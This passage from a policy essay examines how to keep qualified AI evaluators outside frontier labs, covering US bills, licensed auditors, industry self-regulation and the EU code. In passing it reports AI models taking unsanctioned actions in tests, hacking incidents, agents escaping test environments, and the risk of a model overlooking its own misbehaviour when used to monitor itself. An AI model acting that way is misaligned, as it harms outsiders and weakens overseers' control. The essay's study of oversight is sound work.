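Lack of access hindered outside scrutiny most in the cases about misalignment and the speed of research. METR's small teams found things in private documents that outsiders could not have found in the public versions, however many of them had looked. Lack of access also helps explain why Ho and Berg could criticise the labs' biological tests but not redo them.

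A shortage of outside experts would become the main constraint on scrutiny if labs opened up further. The study of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, about a tenth of the technical staff that METR lists. To run the same study at four labs at once, METR would need ten people, or 40% of those staff, and it would have to start again almost as soon as it finished. The shortage is worse in biology because METR's software specialists can't simply take over a virology trial. Outside scrutiny therefore needs both more experts who stay outside the labs and better access for them. Without more experts, documents that labs shared would soon go unread, and without better access, additional experts would only write more essays about the same public system cards.

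A tester's lack of authority affects what happens after a check. The British institute has no legal power over labs, yet labs include its findings in their documents, so a tester doesn't always need power when the lab wants to know about a flaw. But a lab has less reason to welcome a finding that would delay a profitable release or show that it had crossed its own threshold. An evaluator without authority can then only publish what the lab permits and hope that someone with power responds. The American centre had the same problem within government, where its tests of Anthropic's models seem to have had little influence when officials blocked foreign users.

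### Errors that nobody caught

These cases probably make outside scrutiny look better than it is. People know about the miscounted survey answer because METR found it, and the same mistake in a report that nobody reviewed would remain uncorrected. The cases also come disproportionately from labs that give outsiders access. Anthropic appears in so many of them partly because it has published long reports and given METR unusual access, so the number of faults found there can't show that its claims are less reliable than those of xAI or DeepSeek.

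Errors that labs later disclose give some idea of what outsiders miss. In its August report, Anthropic revealed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of its models. According to ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap for eleven months, and the disclosure led it to raise its past assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. An outside virologist could have read every system card from that period without learning of the gap, because Anthropic did not know about it either.

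Even a good test can easily miss rare behaviour. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of the British institute's 43 runs, and at that rate the testers were almost certain to see some. If the rate had been one in a hundred, they would have had about a 65% chance (0.99⁴³) of seeing none. The institute would then probably have reported no problem, and people using the model millions of times would still have encountered the behaviour often.

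Repeating a search can help estimate how many incidents remain undetected. After finding the fourth hacking incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but Anthropic used its own model, Claude, for both searches, so both could have missed any kind of incident that Claude tends to overlook. An outside team searching the same transcripts with its own tools would better test whether there was a fifth.

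## Rules and proposals for keeping qualified evaluators outside the labs

No US federal law requires a lab to let an outside team search its transcripts or test its models. Several bills would change this, but none had become law as of December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. For now, the White House relies on a voluntary accord with six companies, while the European Union relies on a voluntary code backed by an enforceable law.

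### Expertise

The American testing centre could hire more specialists if it could pay them more. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would establish the centre in law and let it pay up to 15 scientists and engineers as much as the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

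The bill authorises $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much the work would cost. The Institute for Progress estimates that $20 million would support about 44 people and $100 million about 220. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), another Obernolte proposal, written with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, authorises the larger sum for three years and doesn't limit how many experts can earn the higher salary. Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

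Britain's institute has hired many technical staff without matching the labs' pay, but senior specialists are harder to recruit. Even the vice president's salary is far below what OpenAI has advertised for a specialist in chemical and biological risk.

Governments can also borrow people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre should attract talented people for "tours of duty". The US Tech Force, run by the Office of Personnel Management, already borrows technology company employees, who keep a job to return to. No figure appears to have been published for how many of them test AI models.

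An engineer on loan to the government from a lab knows how such companies build and test their models, but she has a reason to be lenient with the lab because she will return to it. Patent examiners were lenient even toward firms that were only potential employers. The government could bar her from evaluating her own company's models, but she would then see a rival's secrets, and the rival would have good reason to object.

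Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests that borrowed staff help draft technical rules while permanent staff carry out the audits. An employee on loan from an AI company would then not audit her own employer, but she could still influence the result by helping to write a rule that left out the kind of test her company's model would fail.

Fellowships avoid this conflict because the recruits don't come from labs. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend scholarships that require years of public service in return. American intelligence agencies already use such scholarships to compete with private employers. They would reach students at a good time, since the conference study found that companies recruit people most easily before they settle into an academic career. But a student who starts a biology doctorate now won't finish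 in time to test next year's models. A quicker option in Obernolte's bill is to exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries. The U.S. government could then bring in, for example, a British virologist who has no job at an AI lab to return to.

### Access

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that outsiders should test models before release. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training.

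According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before Congress would make some of this compulsory. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them.
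- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model and rely on independent organisations for the testing.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The main evidence for putting evaluators inside labs comes from METR's reviews, which found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal documents that nobody could have found in the public versions. There is less evidence about what happens when evaluators stay for years. Kwak's account of bank regulators suggests evaluators could come to share the outlook of the people they work with. Moving them from lab to lab would reduce this risk, but they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

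The SAFE AI Act would need many more government testers, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. That would give the centre some time to recruit, but Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast.

None of this would help a university researcher who tests a released model through an ordinary account. The researchers who signed the open letter of March 2024 wanted companies to promise not to ban or sue people for good-faith safety research. Established evaluators also face legal risks. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating METR, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The commission has a legitimate reason to investigate, since such escapes have harmed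 outsiders. Any legal protection would therefore have to distinguish careful testing from reckless testing, which is difficult when experts disagree about how to contain a new model.

### Independence

The simplest safeguard is disclosure. The Great American draft would require licensed evaluators to report who funds them and how they earn their income, and to check their staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. Readers could then discount a report from a compromised evaluator, but disclosure would not reduce its staff's reasons to please the lab.

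A cooling-off period would address those reasons. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they have examined. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict-of-interest rules that make evaluation a lasting profession rather than a "waystation" to a lab job, though they don't specify a waiting period. The Great American draft leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the centre's director, who could impose a waiting period.

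The drawback is that some qualified people would refuse the job. Suppose ten evaluators each have a 10% chance of finding a fault, but the hope of a lab job makes each of them keep quiet about a fifth of what she finds. Each then has an 8% chance of reporting the fault, and the probability that nobody reports it is:

(1 − 0.08)¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If a cooling-off rule ended the leniency but deterred two of the ten evaluators, the remaining eight would miss the fault about as often as before, 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If it deterred three, the chance of a miss would rise to about 48%. As a rough guide, the rule helps only if it deters a smaller share of evaluators than the share of findings otherwise lost to leniency. No study has measured either share for AI evaluators.

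If a small field has only four suitable virologists, a rule that deters one of them removes a quarter of the candidates. The bank examiners' rule deters less than a general ban because it covers only banks the examiner has recently worked on. But an AI evaluator may test every leading lab's models in a year, so even a narrow rule could bar her from the whole industry. Paying evaluators during the waiting period would make the rule easier to accept.

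The best evidence supports changing who chooses and pays the auditor. In Gujarat, assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common pool and repeating some checks together cut false reports by about 80%. Nobody has yet adopted all of these measures for AI, but several proposals include some of them. Thomas would fund testing through a charge on companies that provide computing power, so that no single lab could threaten to withdraw its money. Nguyen and colleagues would use only non-industry money to define what counts as safe. They would let labs pay for shared testing equipment, but labs would have to promise funding and access together for several years so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

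Random assignment also needs several competent evaluators. There may be enough for hacking tests, but random assignment would achieve little in biology if SecureBio were the only qualified group. A government that wants independent assignment therefore has to pay for more specialists first.

### Freedom to publish

The whistleblower provisions of the Great American draft would bar a lab from dismissing, demoting or blacklisting someone for reporting a violation of federal AI law to a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager. Former employees and contractors would have the same protection, and no contract could waive it. A worker who won her case could get her job back and twice her lost pay.

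A virologist could use this draft law to report that her lab had knowingly understated a biological risk in a published risk report, because the draft also forbids such statements. An economist who thought her lab's study of jobs was misleading probably could not, since its ban on them covers only catastrophic risk. Neither would be protected if she went to a newspaper. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one could no longer stop a former employee from talking to a regulator, but it could still stop her from criticising the company in public.

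The protection also applies only against someone who pays the worker. METR takes no payment from labs, so a lab that cut off METR's access after a critical report would probably not break this part of the law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, already protects employees who assess serious safety risks. They can report a grave danger to the authorities even if the lab has broken no law, which is useful because the rules lag behind the technology. Singer, Bateman and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements the act will matter well beyond the state. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 would write state laws such as SB 53 into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The Great American draft would instead bar states from regulating the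 development of AI models for three years. The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Licensed verification organisations

The Great American draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released for discussion on 2 June 2026, describes in detail how private evaluators could gain some public authority. The process would work as follows:

1. An organisation applies to the government's testing centre for a licence. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods can deal with every kind of catastrophic risk the draft covers. These include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight, and models that escape control.
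2. Each large developer, meaning one with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue, hires a licensed organisation within a year of the law's passage. It must arrange a new audit every six months.
3. The developer gives the auditors the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably need. It can set security rules, but the auditors must describe any important limit on their access in their report.
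4. The auditors send the report to the centre. The developer then has 30 days to state what it will do about the findings, and the lead auditor signs an opinion on whether that is enough.
5. If the auditors find that a violation poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, they must tell the attorney general within seven days. A developer that refuses access or skips an audit can be fined up to $1 million a day.

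Licensing auditors would greatly improve access, because a licensed auditor could demand internal evidence that METR needed Anthropic's permission to see. The auditor would also have somewhere to report an alarming finding, which METR lacks.

The main capture risk is that each lab would choose and presumably pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. Auditors would compete for a handful of rich clients, and a lab could look for the most lenient one. The standard also requires a lot of judgement, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An auditor who wanted to keep a client could estimate the benefits generously.

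The draft also protects auditors from most lawsuits. If a model they had approved caused a catastrophe, victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Supporters can argue that a group the size of METR could not survive a lawsuit over billions of dollars in damage, so without this protection the best evaluators might refuse the work. This is plausible, especially since some insurers already exclude harm from AI. But the protection also removes one reason for auditors to be careful.

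Supporters can answer the wider charge of capture by pointing to the licence, which the centre must revoke if the auditor loses its independence, departs from its approved methods or passes models that turn out to be unacceptably risky. The centre can also order a second audit to check the first. But Gujarat's auditors falsified readings even though they could lose their certificates. The second audit is also weaker than Gujarat's repeat checks if the lab hires that auditor too. The centre could fix this by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a pool, which could draw on the fees the draft already lets it collect from large developers.

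Few existing groups could get a licence on their own. METR, SecureBio and Irregular each specialise in one kind of risk, so they would have to merge, hire or work together to cover the full list of risks. The audit rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, leaving time for about five rounds of audits. A biologist might hesitate to leave a secure job for a profession that could disappear so soon.

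### An industry body under government supervision

The other leading design is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

An April 2026 article on Lawfare pointed out that part of such a body already exists for AI, since every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. But membership is voluntary and no agency supervises the forum. In July Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by industry, with a board of independent technical experts. Labs would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had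 helped develop a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but the administration had not decided how to fund the body or what it would test.

President Trump has so far chosen a looser approach. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which carries no penalties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials with no budget or legal authority of its own. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force answers to him and his chief of staff.

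Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. No new laws or rules were discussed at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

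In early December, six AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for standards on controlling models and for reviews by their boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is still non-binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The pool of experienced auditors is small, so the companies may turn to general consulting firms or sign contracts with evaluators they already use.

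In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the accord puts the companies' own boards in charge of the audits and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. The auditors' findings could therefore stay inside the companies that pay for them.

Thomas describes a stronger version. Congress would require every American company with a model above a certain size to join. The board would have two or three more independent members than industry ones, and a candidate would need majority support from both groups. The organisation's own staff would audit labs from the choice of training data onwards, and models would have to pass safety tests even for internal use. The supervising agency would have to approve every rule, and could write its own if the organisation failed to act. Labs could appeal to the agency and then to the courts.

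If labs wrote their own rules, they might make them weak. ARI, an advocacy group, argues that people who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the regulator set the standards after hearing from industry and never be allowed to lower them. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to borrowers' payments to credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. They also warn that a board's public members can gradually acquire conflicts of interest, so that a nominally independent majority may not be independent.

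Thomas replies that every form of regulation risks capture, and that rival labs have a reason to want one another's models examined. This rivalry should help prevent favouritism towards one company, but it protects less against rules that are too lax on every lab, because such rules save them all money.

His argument about staff is better. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever pay civil servants that much, but says an industry-funded body could. He adds that presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board may be better protected from politics. The American testing centre's recent history supports this second point, since the government removed one director after a few days and paused the centre's public reports.

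Vinh Nguyen, one of the critics, also thinks self-regulation can work, but he argues in CFR's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that it needs the government and other interested groups to take part. On the available evidence, Thomas's version would do more than the accord does to keep experts outside the labs because it would create well-paid permanent jobs for them, but it needs a law that nobody has passed.

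### The European code

Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI models (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to their own tests. Signing is a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must show it in another way.

The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The second exception is reasonable, because there may be no qualified evaluators available to hire. But it means that every biosecurity expert who joins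 a lab makes it a little easier for labs to go without outside tests.

The code does more for independent researchers than the American proposals do. Companies agree to give some of them free access to released models and not to retaliate against them for their tests or publications if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who receives the findings | Status in December 2026 |
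|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The lab | Presumably the lab | The lab's board | Signed, not binding |
| Great American draft | The lab, from a licensed list | Presumably the lab | The testing centre and some state attorneys general; the public gets summaries | Discussion draft |
| Thomas's self-regulatory body | The body uses its own staff | Computing providers, through a levy | The body; publication not specified | Proposal |
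| European code | The lab | Usually the lab | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Voluntary, backed by the AI Act |

Only Thomas's plan takes both the choice of evaluator and the payment away from the lab. None of the four would routinely publish full reports, so an insurer would still depend on a summary. All four also concentrate on catastrophes, and none would cover claims about jobs, where outside economists are most useful.

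### Whether AI can replace missing evaluators

All these plans need more skilled people, unless AI can do much of the work. A small team can now use AI agents to write tests, run them and read millions of pages of results. If agents make each evaluator several times as productive, losing a few colleagues to the labs may not matter much.

How much this helps depends on how much of the job an agent can do. If agents can do a share *a* of the work, and do it *s* times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by:

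1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If agents can do 60% of an audit of a lab's records ten times as fast, the audit takes a little under half as long. People still have to interview staff, decide what to look for and judge what the results mean. In a laboratory trial with beginners, agents might do only 10% of the work, because they can't make cells grow faster, and the trial would speed up by only about 10%. AI therefore helps least in biology, where outside specialists are among the hardest to replace.

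Labs also have the tools that outside evaluators use, and better ones. OpenAI's researchers use models months before the public can, so an outsider may have to examine a new model with the help of an older, weaker one. If both sides become more productive, labs will also produce more models and claims to check, and outside evaluators will fall behind unless their productivity grows as fast as the labs'.

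An evaluator who relies on a lab's model also risks the lab cutting off her access or seeing what she is looking for. The model might miss faults that it shares with its successor, which could have happened when Anthropic used Claude to search for Claude's own misbehaviour. Using models from several companies would reduce that risk. An evaluator can also run an open-weight model on her own computers, which keeps her questions private, but such a model is usually less capable.

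Labs could remove much of this disadvantage by lending evaluators their strongest internal models as tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have given or promised some evaluators access close to that of their own staff, but neither company is legally required to continue.
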